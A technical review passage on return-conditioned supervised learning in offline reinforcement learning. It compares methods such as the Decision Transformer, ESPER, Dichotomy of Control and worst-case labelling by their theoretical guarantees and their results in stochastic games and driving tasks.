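Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, explain why, in a deterministic environment, the ordinary procedure can't do better than the best recorded episode. The requested return has to start at a total that some episode earned and then fall by the rewards received, so the model can only reproduce a recorded total. They propose requesting, in each state, the highest return recorded from that state. In the counterexample, this produces the third row of the table.

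Liu and colleagues then change the labels by working backwards through each episode and replacing a step's return-to-go with its reward plus the best return recorded from the next state, whenever that is higher. One pass raises the return-to-go at X from 0 to 1 for the 50 walks that go from there to the junction. A model asked for 1 at X then always goes to the junction and earns the point. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, $H-1$ passes are enough to reach the best policy that uses only actions found in the data. The relabelling closely resembles dynamic programming, which probably explains most of the stitching. Their finite-data bound is for the version without relabelling, and it still includes the inverse of the coverage.

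### What the alternatives require

The comparison with dynamic programming depends on which assumptions are easier to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their results with a 2021 bound for a cautious form of dynamic programming and with new bounds for cloning the best episodes. The cloning method keeps the top few per cent of episodes by return and copies their actions, without taking a return as input.

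| | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming | Cloning the best episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data must contain | The requested return, from every state the model visits | The single steps that the best policy takes | High-return episodes through every state the model visits |
| Environment | Nearly deterministic | Any | Nearly deterministic |
| The user must choose | An achievable target | No target | The share of episodes to keep |
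| The network must represent | The recorded action frequencies for each return | The values, and the result of every update to them | The actions in the best episodes |
| Extra data to halve the guaranteed error | 16 times | 4 times in an ideal version, 32 times in a practical one | 16 times |

Dynamic programming clearly does better on the first three rows, but the fourth is its weak point. A value network trains on targets made of the reward plus its own current estimate for the next state. The theory requires *Bellman completeness*, which means the network can represent the result of one update to any set of values it can represent. A larger network may not help, because it can represent more sets of values and must then represent their updates too. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, describes the condition as very restrictive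 and unlikely to hold in practice.

Without the condition, dynamic programming can also need exponentially many samples. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists proofs of this for value-based learning, which hold even when the network can represent every policy's true values and the data cover all the relevant features. Recorded episodes can sometimes make up for the missing condition. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves this for values that are linear in known features, given strong coverage.

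Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct a family of deterministic environments in which return conditioning has an advantage over Q-learning. The best policy and its values are simple functions of the state, but the immediate rewards zigzag from one state to the next. A value network that starts at zero has to represent those rewards after its first update, so its width must grow in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned network needs only 16 hidden units for an environment of any size. In simulations, a conditioned network of that size earned the best possible return at every environment size tested, while Q-learning never beat a policy that always takes the same action, even with hundreds of units. However, three quarters of the training episodes came from the optimal policy, and Zhou and colleagues conditioned the network on the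 exact optimal return.

Cloning the best episodes has nearly the same weaknesses as conditioning. In the four-state example, the top episodes come mostly from the bad room unless the user keeps only an exponentially small share of the episodes. Conditioning also trains on the poor episodes that cloning discards, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect it to do better when those episodes contain useful information about getting around the environment.

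I don't think their bounds support this, though.

At a coverage of 1%, the conditioning bound includes a factor of 100. Keeping only the top 1% of episodes multiplies the cloning bound by about 3, the fourth root of 100. If the other constants are equal, cloning has the better proven guarantee. Any gain from the poor episodes would have to come from generalisation that the bound doesn't measure.

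In a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained model is still optimal if the user requests the best achievable return and the data contain it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend return conditioning for such tasks, particularly when the behaviour policy was already good, because it is much simpler to train than dynamic programming methods.

### When could a network generalise to an unseen return?

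A network can act correctly on a request it has never seen if the same rule links returns to actions throughout, as with the lever at M, and the network can represent few other rules. Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly note, about their finite-data result, that with a small, well-structured set of candidate policies, a model can learn from low-return episodes how to meet high-return requests. But the bound in their theorem divides by the coverage, so it gives no guarantee for a return that never occurs.

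Zhou and colleagues prove that no general guarantee is possible for models whose only inputs are the current state and the return-to-go. Their proof uses two environments that produce identical training examples. In the shortest version, an agent pulls a left or right lever at each of two steps. In World 1, the right lever gives a reward of 1 at step 1 and the left lever gives a reward of 1 at step 2. In World 2, the left lever gives a reward of 1 at both steps. All other pulls give no reward.

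| World | Episode | Rewards | Example at step 1 | Example at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0, 1 | 1 to go → left | 1 to go → left |
| 1 | right, right | 1, 0 | 1 to go → right | 0 to go → right |
| 2 | left, right | 1, 0 | 1 to go → left | 0 to go → right |
| 2 | right, left | 0, 1 | 1 to go → right | 1 to go → left |

Both worlds give the same four examples, so any training method produces the same model in both. The best return is 2 in each, but it requires starting with the right lever in World 1 and the left lever in World 2. If a model asked for a return of 2 starts with the left lever with probability *p*, its average first reward is $1-p$ in World 1 and *p* in World 2, so it loses at least half a point on average in one of them. Both worlds are deterministic, and the data include both levers at both steps. An algorithm that uses the individual rewards can tell the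 worlds apart.

A Decision Transformer takes a sequence as input, so it could in principle recover each reward by subtracting successive returns-to-go. For this case, Zhou and colleagues need the extra assumption that a network asked for an unseen return behaves like a mixture of its responses to recorded examples in the same state. In their example, two recorded episodes each earned 1 point, one on the first step and the other on the second. When asked for a return of 2, the model mixes its responses to the examples that earned 1 and picks the worthless first action half the time. Because the assumption rules out extrapolation, this result doesn't show whether real networks extrapolate.

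A theorem can give guarantees for unseen targets if it assumes how rewards continue beyond the data. In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove such a guarantee for diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. They train a model to generate samples with a requested reward, and bound the gap between that request and the samples' average reward. In the main case, they assume that the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that the reward is linear within it. A higher request pushes samples more strongly towards high rewards but also moves them further from the training data, where quality may be worse. The improvement depends on the balance between these effects and on how harmful it is to leave the region that the data cover. The model generates each sample in full before receiving a reward, so there are no later decisions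 to stitch together.

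## Theory: how much conditioning can improve on the data

The bounds so far compare a conditioned model with the requested return or with the best possible policy. Another useful comparison is with the behaviour policy that generated the data. Whether conditioning improves on that policy, and by how much, depends on how success is defined and on whether the data mix attempts at different goals.

### What does imitating successes optimise?

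Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the simplest kind of request. Every episode either succeeds or fails, and the model imitates only the successful ones. Success could mean winning a game, reaching a goal state or earning exactly the requested return. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the probability of success after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the behaviour policy, and $V(s)$ for the behaviour policy's overall probability of success from *s*. The reweighting formula becomes

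$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} .$$

If an action's success rate is 10% above the average for its state, its probability rises by 10%.

Small differences in success rates therefore produce small changes in the policy. Russo's example is a machine with two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. The better arm accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so the conditioned model pulls it 50.5% of the time and succeeds with probability $0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. Conditioning gains 0.00005 out of a possible 0.005, or 1%, however much data the model is trained on.

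Russo calls the relevant quantity *action-influence*. It measures how much the behaviour policy's choice of action affects the chance of success. To calculate it, take the standard deviation of $Q(s,a)$ over the behaviour policy's actions, divide by the mean, $V(s)$, and square the result. For the two arms, this is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action or if all its actions succeed equally often. Russo proves that at every state

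$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)} \;=\; \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a \mid s)} \;=\; \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{V(s)}\right)^2 .$$

The left side is the relative gain in success from using the new policy for one step and the behaviour policy afterwards. The middle is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the new policy differs from the behaviour policy. The right side is action-influence. All three equal 0.0001 in the example.

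The identity follows from the reweighting formula, which changes each action's probability by the same percentage as its success rate differs from the average. The chi-squared divergence is the average square of the percentage change in probability, and action-influence is the average square of the percentage difference in success rate, so they are equal. The gain is the average product of the two percentages, so it equals them too.

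Russo uses this to show that conditioning exactly solves an optimisation problem:

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(s) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,I(s) .$$

Here $d(s)$ is the average number of visits to *s* per recorded episode, $d_+(s)$ is the same average among successful episodes, $\chi^2(s)$ is the divergence of $\pi$ from the behaviour policy at *s*, and $I(s)$ is the action-influence at *s*. The objective adds up the one-step gains over the states the behaviour policy visits. The constraint limits how far $\pi$ can move from the behaviour policy.

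A chi-squared limit restricts rare actions especially tightly, because it divides the squared change in an action's probability by the original probability. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 visits. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a new policy could take that action about 1% of the time. With a limit of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which other methods use, it could take the action about 16% of the time.

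The theorem shows that no other change within the limit would give a larger first-order gain, but it doesn't show that the limit is sensible. The limit equals the amount by which conditioning happens to move the policy. In the two-armed example, switching entirely to the better arm would be a change of 1, which is 10,000 times the limit and would be safe given enough data.

Conditioning can improve greatly on the data when some actions succeed much more often than others. In the earlier example, where the good action succeeds 99% of the time but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time, conditioning on success raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%, while the best policy would reach 99%.

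### Why can't exact conditioning lower the success rate?

Suppose the new policy chooses one action and the behaviour policy chooses the rest. The probability of success is then the average of $Q^2$ divided by $V$, which is at least $V$ because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. For the same reason, using the new policy for the second step and every later step can't lower the result. Russo shows that the new policy's success rate from each state is at least $V(s)\,(1 + I(s))$. It can be much higher, since gains at successive steps compound.

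The argument holds in stochastic environments because $Q$ averages over random outcomes. But it assumes that the model reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, and a network with training errors could do worse than the behaviour policy.

Russo suggests using the size of the policy change as a diagnostic, because a developer can compute it by querying the old and new models on recorded successes, without running new episodes. If the policy has barely changed, exact conditioning can improve it only a little. Russo leaves open how well this works with real networks, where a large change might also come from a poor fit.

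### Fine-tuning language models on successful answers

Language model developers often have a model generate many answers, then train it on the good ones. Russo points out that this is the same operation as conditioning on success. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. STaR, for example, trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. The resulting model takes no target as input because training has fixed the target as success.

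The transitions are deterministic, so conditioning is much more powerful than in the two-armed example. If success depends only on the finished text, a model that fits the successes exactly will generate only successful answers to any prompt that the original model sometimes answered correctly. Real models fall short because developers have few answers per prompt and want the model to handle new prompts.

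Russo also bounds the effect of an imperfect fit. If the model's average loss over a whole answer exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from the exact model's by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where *M* measures how much the states in successful records differ from those that arise when the model is used. Russo gives $M = 1$ for all deterministic transitions, including language generation, but this holds only if the prompt is fixed. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 1% success rate. About 99% of the successful answers are then to easy prompts, so a model can have a low average loss on the successful answers and still fail nearly every hard prompt.

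### When success differs from the average return

Many tasks give a return on a scale, so the user has to decide what counts as success. Russo describes a conversion that preserves the average return. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. An episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labeled a success. The probability of success then equals the average rescaled return, so exact conditioning can't lower the average.

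A more common approach is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo shows that, at each state, the one-step gain in average return is the gain from the faithful labels multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation},$$

where $\tilde I$ is the action-influence under the threshold. The correlation is between how good each action looks under the threshold and how good it is on average. A threshold can help by separating actions more sharply, but a negative correlation turns the gain into a loss.

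Russo illustrates this with 100 arms that the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One special arm averages 0.9 and usually gives a reward close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or near 1. The behaviour policy averages 0.504, and the faithful labels raise this to 0.507. With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm succeeds about 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so the average rises to about 0.512. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm succeeds only about 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%, so the average falls to about 0.501.

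The gambling example is an extreme version of the same problem. Requesting a return of 5 raises its probability from 1/6 to 1/2 but lowers the average return. Requesting a return of 1 raises its probability from 1/2 to 5/6 and also raises the average. Both results agree with Russo's guarantee, which applies to the event the user requested. In longer episodes, the model must also track how much of the total remains to be earned, as the Decision Transformer does with its return-to-go.

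### Mixing attempts at different goals

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that a goal-conditioned model can get worse when it trains on its own relabelled attempts, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. This seems to contradict Russo's conclusion.

Their analysis splits the training into two steps. Write $\beta(a \mid s,e)$ for the policy that collected data when asked for goal *e*. Relabelling ignores which goal the agent was pursuing, so the method first averages these policies into one:

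$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e \beta(a \mid s, e)\, P(e \mid s) .$$

Conditioning then reweights the average policy by each action's success at the requested goal, as in Russo's formula. The reweighting never lowers performance, but the averaging can lower it by more than the reweighting raises it.

A simplified version of one of their experiments shows how. A left button turns on a red light 70% of the time and a green light 30% of the time. A right button turns on the green light 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The initial policy is optimal, pressing left when asked for red and right when asked for green. If users request the two lights equally often, the pooled data contain equal numbers of left and right presses. Of the episodes that ended with a green light, 3/7 used the left button, so the retrained model presses left 3/7 of the time when asked for green. Its success rate on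 green requests falls from 0.4 to about 0.357. Repeating the process lowers it to 0.335, then 0.322, and eventually towards 0.3, because the model presses left more often each round.

The two results make different comparisons. The pooled policy turns on the green light 35% of the time, so the retrained model, at 35.7%, improves on it. Russo guarantees this improvement, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove it too. But an agent that already responds to requests has a better policy for each goal than the pooled average. Russo considers one definition of success and one behaviour policy, so there are no separate policies to average. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise prove that if a user cares about only one goal and always requests it while collecting data, exact repeated training reaches the best policy for that goal.

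For several goals, they propose *normalised* training. The method trains the usual goal-conditioned model $\pi(a \mid s,e)$ and a second model $\pi_N(a \mid s)$ that copies the pooled data without seeing any goal. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to

$$\beta(a \mid s,e) \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s,e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)} .$$

The method reweights the old policy for the goal by this ratio, which measures how much better an action is than average for that goal. In the example, the model keeps pressing right for green. To guarantee near-optimal results, the method must also discard a relabelled episode unless the policies for the requested and achieved goals would have produced it with similar probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues found that discarding episodes was unnecessary in practice.

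Their experiments suggest that the averaging problem is easy to miss. On the goal-reaching tasks from Ghosh and colleagues' original paper, normalising improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62% when they made the distribution of goals uneven. They suspect that the original benchmarks were accidentally easy because the data were close to uniform.

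### Acting, relabelling and retraining

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) shows the same failure in an environment with two states and two actions. Suppose each action leads to its own state 60% of the time and to the other state 40% of the time, and users request both states equally often. The best policy succeeds 60% of the time. After one round of relabelling and retraining, the model takes the right action 60% of the time, so its success rate is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Further rounds don't change this, because the pooled data still contain both actions equally often.

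This example depends on noise, because relabelling would never credit the wrong action if each action always led to its own state. Štrupl and colleagues' near-optimality result for almost deterministic environments holds after any fixed number of rounds. For an unlimited number of rounds, their proof also requires either that episodes sometimes start from each relevant combination of state, remaining time and goal, or that each such combination has only one best action. Mixing a little random behaviour into the policy after every round removes the need for either condition.

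They also identify a version that converges to the best policy even in noisy environments. It trains only on attempts that achieved the goal the agent was pursuing at the time, so attempts at one goal never affect the policy for another. However, it discards most of its data and learns more slowly. Srivastava and colleagues draw requests from the highest-scoring past episodes, which can have a similar effect. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the agent's memory gradually fills with episodes in which it requested 1 and received 1. But if high returns are rare and attempts at them often end in low returns, drawing requests this way can steer the agent away from behavior that earns moderate returns but does better on average.

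Russo left open whether repeated conditioning on one fixed definition of success converges. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it does for a broad class of environments, including stochastic ones. The success rate approaches that of the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. A 2022 proof for reward-weighted regression, an older method with the same update, required every reward to be positive and didn't show how many rounds the method needs.

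Convergence can be slow. In Russo's two-armed example, each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so it would take 55 rounds to close half the gap to the best policy and about 230 to pull the better arm 99% of the time. For one-step problems, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but the constant becomes large when the two best actions are nearly equal. For longer problems with discounting (which gives later rewards less weight), their bound on the number of rounds is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall and the exponent *p* can be arbitrarily large, though fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Standard dynamic programming needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

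Brun and Sun see the slowness partly as an advantage because gradual changes make learning more stable. Their proofs assume exact success rates at every round. With finite data, a good but rare action could disappear from the sample, and no later round would bring it back. Each round also needs the latest policy's success rates, which usually requires collecting new episodes, so a fixed dataset allows only the first round.

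### Requesting the best recorded return

Liu and colleagues try to get more from a fixed dataset by requesting the highest return recorded from each state. They prove that a perfectly trained model does at least as well with these requests as with any that follow the usual subtraction rule.

Liu and colleagues state this theorem without assuming a deterministic environment, but it needs that assumption. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1, the highest recorded return is 1, so their method takes the gamble, while an ordinary request for 0.99 gets 0.99 every time. They have a separate bound for stochastic environments, but it only limits how far the trained model falls below a perfectly trained version of their method, which may itself take the gamble.

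In large environments, most states appear only once, so the method must estimate the highest return with a second network. Liu and colleagues recommend quantile regression, which predicts the value that a chosen fraction of the recorded returns fall below. The user then has to choose this fraction instead of a return, and the right choice depends on coverage. In a simulated maze, the agent had to combine episodes that moved towards a junction with others that went from there to the goal. When 10% of the episodes reached the goal, a fraction of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

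They also tested the method on nine datasets of simulated robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The small RvS network scored 602 in total with the method, against 524 with the best single rule for choosing the initial request. Picking the best of the three tested rules separately for each dataset would have given RvS 587, so much of that gain comes from not having to choose a request. The method raised a Decision Transformer's total only from 673 to 688. A transformer that also used learned action values, as in dynamic programming, scored 808.

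## Experiments in games and tasks with chance

The theory predicts that a return-conditioned model will copy lucky gambles no matter how much data it trains on. Paster and colleagues tested this with a Decision Transformer in three games of chance. They compared it with ESPER, their own remedy, and with conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed dataset by dynamic programming and deliberately keeps its value estimates low.

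### Three games

The first game is the gambling example with two slot machines and a safe action. The dataset contains 100,000 plays chosen at random.

The second is Connect Four, in which two players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The model's opponent plays perfectly, except that when its best move is in the rightmost column, it fails to play there 20% of the time. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The dataset has 1 million steps. Half of the games come from a strong player who sometimes moves at random, and half from a player who uses only the rightmost column and wins if the opponent fails to block.

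The third is a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles while new tiles appear at random. Making a 128 tile scores 1 and ends the game. The 5 million recorded steps come from a random player and a trained expert.

The table shows each method's best average score. The maximum is 1 in every game, and the scores for the two conditioned models use their best target.

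| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result matches the theoretical value of −0.17 for a requested return of 1. The measured score had a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs.

Connect Four is a milder test because most of the recorded wins probably came from good play. If the strong player won every game, and the right-column player won a fifth and lost the rest, five sixths of the wins would be the strong player's. A perfect model asked to win would then try the right-column trick in one game out of six and average about 0.73, close to the measured 0.80. Conservative Q-learning did worse than the Decision Transformer here, so dynamic programming doesn't always have the advantage when chance is involved.

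The paper gives two different Connect Four scores for the return-conditioned model. The text puts its best average at 0.2, or 60% of games won, while the table gives 0.80, or about 90%. The lower score probably belongs to a small feedforward network trained in the same way, which scored 0.24 in the appendix, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Paster and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames. As the data grew, ESPER's results moved closer to the requested returns, but the return-conditioned model did not improve.

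### How ESPER removes luck from the label

ESPER keeps the Decision Transformer's training procedure but changes the number attached to each action. It works in three stages.

First, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It is trained using two other networks. One predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and the sorting network learns to make these predictions accurate, so the clusters have to separate different ways of behaving. The other predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster, and the sorting network learns to make these predictions worse. It therefore has to put the second slot machine's wins and losses together, because a cluster containing only that machine's wins would reveal the outcome of the spin in advance. If the sorting network were trained only to worsen the next-state predictions, it could put every trajectory in the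 same cluster.

Next, ESPER estimates the average return in each cluster. In the gambling game, the ideal clusters are the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1.

Finally, ESPER trains the policy to predict actions from the state and this average. Only the safe action now has the label 1, so a model asked for 1 always takes it. Requesting a return therefore means asking for behavior that earns that much on average. In Connect Four, the model could win or lose almost every game on request, and in 2048 it could win anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time.

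Paster and colleagues also trained several versions on the gambling game with different settings. The policies scored worse when the clusters leaked information about the spins.

The method needs a reasonably good model of how states change. It also trains networks against each other, which can make training sensitive to its settings. Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the weight on predicting actions separately for each game. The same data can be clustered in many ways, and the choice affects the final score. An average may also make little sense for other kinds of target, such as goal images.

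Yang and colleagues add two objections. ESPER accounts for chance in the next state but not in the reward, so it would miss a random payout that left the state unchanged. It also merges clusters that have the same average return, even if they contain very different behaviours, and the policy may then mix those behaviours.

They also found an error in the original version of the theorem behind ESPER, which covered policies that see only the current state. Suppose an agent sets two switches in turn, and one cluster contains the episodes in which the switches matched. Both settings of each switch are equally common in that cluster. A policy that can't remember the first switch will therefore set the second at random and fail to match them half the time, even though nothing in the environment is random. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, but report that policies without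 memory work well in practice.

### A learned summary of the future

*Dichotomy of Control*, by Yang and colleagues, goes further and removes the return from the policy's input. During training, one network compresses the next 20 steps into a summary, and the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history and this summary. The summary may describe what the agent will do, but to meet the condition in their theorem it must contain no extra information about the next reward or state. To enforce this, the method trains another network to use the summary to tell the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and penalises the summary when that network succeeds.

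At test time there is no future to summarise, so the method samples many possible summaries suited to the starting state, predicts the average return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest prediction. The user doesn't have to choose a target return. Because the method compares averages, it can't choose a gamble just for its rare high return.

Earlier methods also learned summaries of the future, but limited only the total amount of information in them. A tight limit prevents the policy from learning distinct behaviours, and a loose one lets the summary include chance outcomes.

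Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the earlier one-step problem, in which the good arm pays 1 with probability $1-p$ and the bad arm pays 1 with probability *p*. Only a fraction *p* of the recorded pulls use the good arm. With 1,000 recorded pulls, a return-conditioned model chose the two arms equally often for every *p* from 0.1 to 0.5, as the theory predicts. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score across the same range.

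On FrozenLake, a grid of ice where the agent often slips sideways, the advantage of Dichotomy of Control over the Decision Transformer depended on the quality of the recorded behaviour. The data were 100 episodes from a trained policy that took random actions 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. At 30%, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control, even on slippery ice. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably. A noisy environment therefore did little harm when the recorded behaviour was good, probably because most successes then came from good actions.

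Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their actions, with the largest gains on robots that are harder to control, such as the humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

### Conditioning on advantages or with a critic

Value estimates offer a more direct way to average out luck. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses dynamic programming to estimate the value of each recorded state and action. It then labels every action with its advantage over the state's average and trains a transformer to predict actions from these labels. At test time, another network estimates the highest advantage recorded in the current state, and the transformer takes this estimate as its target.

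On the shortened 2048 game, the advantage model learned to make the 128 tile every time, beating ESPER. A Decision Transformer and a model that cloned the best 10% of episodes learned worse policies that relied on luck. The advantage model also beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noisy actions.

The result depends on how the method estimates values. It uses *expectile regression*, a form of averaging that can give more weight to the higher values in the data. Heavy weighting approximates the value of the best recorded action, which helps with stitching. But because the network learns from recorded next states, heavy weighting also favours states that the agent reached by luck. In their stochastic tests, Gao and colleagues used the ordinary average by default, which avoids this problem but loses some of the benefit of dynamic programming.

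Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the recorded return as the input but change the training loss. They train a critic, a network that predicts the average and spread of the returns that follow an action. The policy still learns to imitate the recorded actions, but the loss also penalizes it if the critic's average for its chosen action is far from the requested return. They argue that this avoids a weakness of methods that relabel the data, such as ESPER, whose labels may not match the returns-to-go that the model receives at test time.

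On the two-armed problem, with 10,000 recorded pulls, the critic-guided model came close to the best possible score, as did Dichotomy of Control, while the ordinary Decision Transformer failed. This test is easier than it looks because the penalty is based on the gap between the request and the critic's average, divided by the spread, and the two arms have the same spread, so the division doesn't change which arm is favoured. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with the earlier choice between a 1% chance of 100 points and a certain 10, where the spreads differ. For a request of 100, the gamble's average of 1 is 99 points too low, but its spread is about 10, so the scaled gap is about 10. The certain option is 90 points too low, but its spread is close to zero, so its scaled gap is far larger. An accurate critic would therefore push the policy towards the gamble, whereas without the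 division it would favour the certain 10.

### Driving behind an unpredictable car

Chance can also come from other people's decisions. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a simple driving task in which a car follows another along a straight road for 10 seconds. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away. The agent driving the car behind can't predict which will happen. It earns points for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The data consist of about 100,000 steps from controllers that range from cautious to reckless.

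Their remedy is to train two separate transformers, one to predict what the driver might do and one to predict how the world might respond. Each has a few binary variables, whose settings represent different driving styles in the first model and different responses from traffic in the second. At every step, the method searches with these learned models by predicting the outcome of each driving style under each response, which takes at most 256 combinations. It then picks the style whose worst predicted return is highest and takes that style's first action.

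| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Separate models for driver and world | 78.5 | 100% |
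| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

A Decision Transformer asked for the highest recorded return crashed every time the car in front braked. With a modest target, it stayed safe but didn't take full advantage of a clear road.

The Trajectory Transformer predicts complete trajectories, including states and rewards, and searches for one with a high return. In a driving task, an aggressive search sometimes led to crashes because it selected a predicted future in which the car in front kept going. Search therefore has the same flaw as return conditioning if it selects the world's response along with the agent's actions.

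The advantage of separate models was much smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. Villaflor and colleagues trained on one town and tested in dense traffic in another. The separate models completed 96.3% of routes, against 92.0% for a Decision Transformer asked for the highest recorded return, 96.0% for one with a tuned target, and 99.0% for implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer had the best average driving score of the learned methods, at 70.4 against 68.5 for the separate models. This difference was well within the variation between training runs.

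A good target can therefore make up for much of the optimism, but Villaflor and colleagues describe their tuned values as quite arbitrary and hard to guess without trial runs. A learner that has only a fixed dataset can't make trial runs.

### Opponents stronger than those in the data

Averaging returns is not enough if an opponent changes its behaviour, because a move that won only because the recorded opponent was weak has a high average return in the data but may lose to a stronger one. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) therefore label each action with its worst-case return, which assumes that the opponent makes the most damaging recorded reply and the agent then plays its own best recorded moves. Two networks estimate these values by working backwards, using expectile regression to approximate the minimum over the opponent's moves and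 the maximum over the agent's. A Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

The Connect Four experiment used 1 million steps of data from a mixture of near-random and near-optimal play. The model moved first and was always asked for a win. The opponents played the best move a fixed share of the time and otherwise moved at random.

| How often the opponent played the best move | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Worst-case labels |
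|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Worst-case labels helped most against an opponent that played the best move 70% of the time. The first player in Connect Four can always force a win, but all three models lost almost every game to a perfect opponent, so changing the label wasn't enough to make any of them play the whole game well.

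Tang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots that an adversary pushed off course, and scored each method against the most damaging of eight adversaries. Worst-case labels scored highest on five of nine datasets, ESPER on three, and the ordinary Decision Transformer on one. Tang and colleagues tried the same set of targets for each method in the environment and used the best one for these scores.

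Worst-case labels can also make a model too cautious. In Connect Four against an opponent that moved at random half the time, the most pessimistic setting scored lower than a moderate one.

The method assumes that nothing is random once both players have moved. It approximates the agent's best next move by taking the maximum over the recorded next states as well, so in a game with dice it would treat a lucky roll as something the agent could choose. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) attributes the method's failure to produce robust play in stochastic games to this assumption, and adds a separate value function to account for random transitions.

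### Replacing the observed result with an estimate

All of these remedies replace the result that happened to follow an action, or correct for it, with an estimate of what the agent's own behaviour causes. The gambling game shows the effect of three of the new labels, assuming exact estimates:

| Action | Recorded returns | Average return (ESPER) | Advantage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 5 or −15 | −5 | −2.83 | −15 |
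| Second machine | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | −0.33 | −6 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 3.17 | 1 |

The first machine has the highest recorded return, but for every other label, only the safe action has the highest value. A model asked for the highest value of one of those other labels will therefore choose correctly. In other games, the best action can depend on the label. In the introductory example of Tang and colleagues, one action has the better average but a worst case of 0, while the other has a worst case of 1. The average is the right guide if the opponent will keep playing as it did in the data, and the worst case is safer if the opponent might improve.

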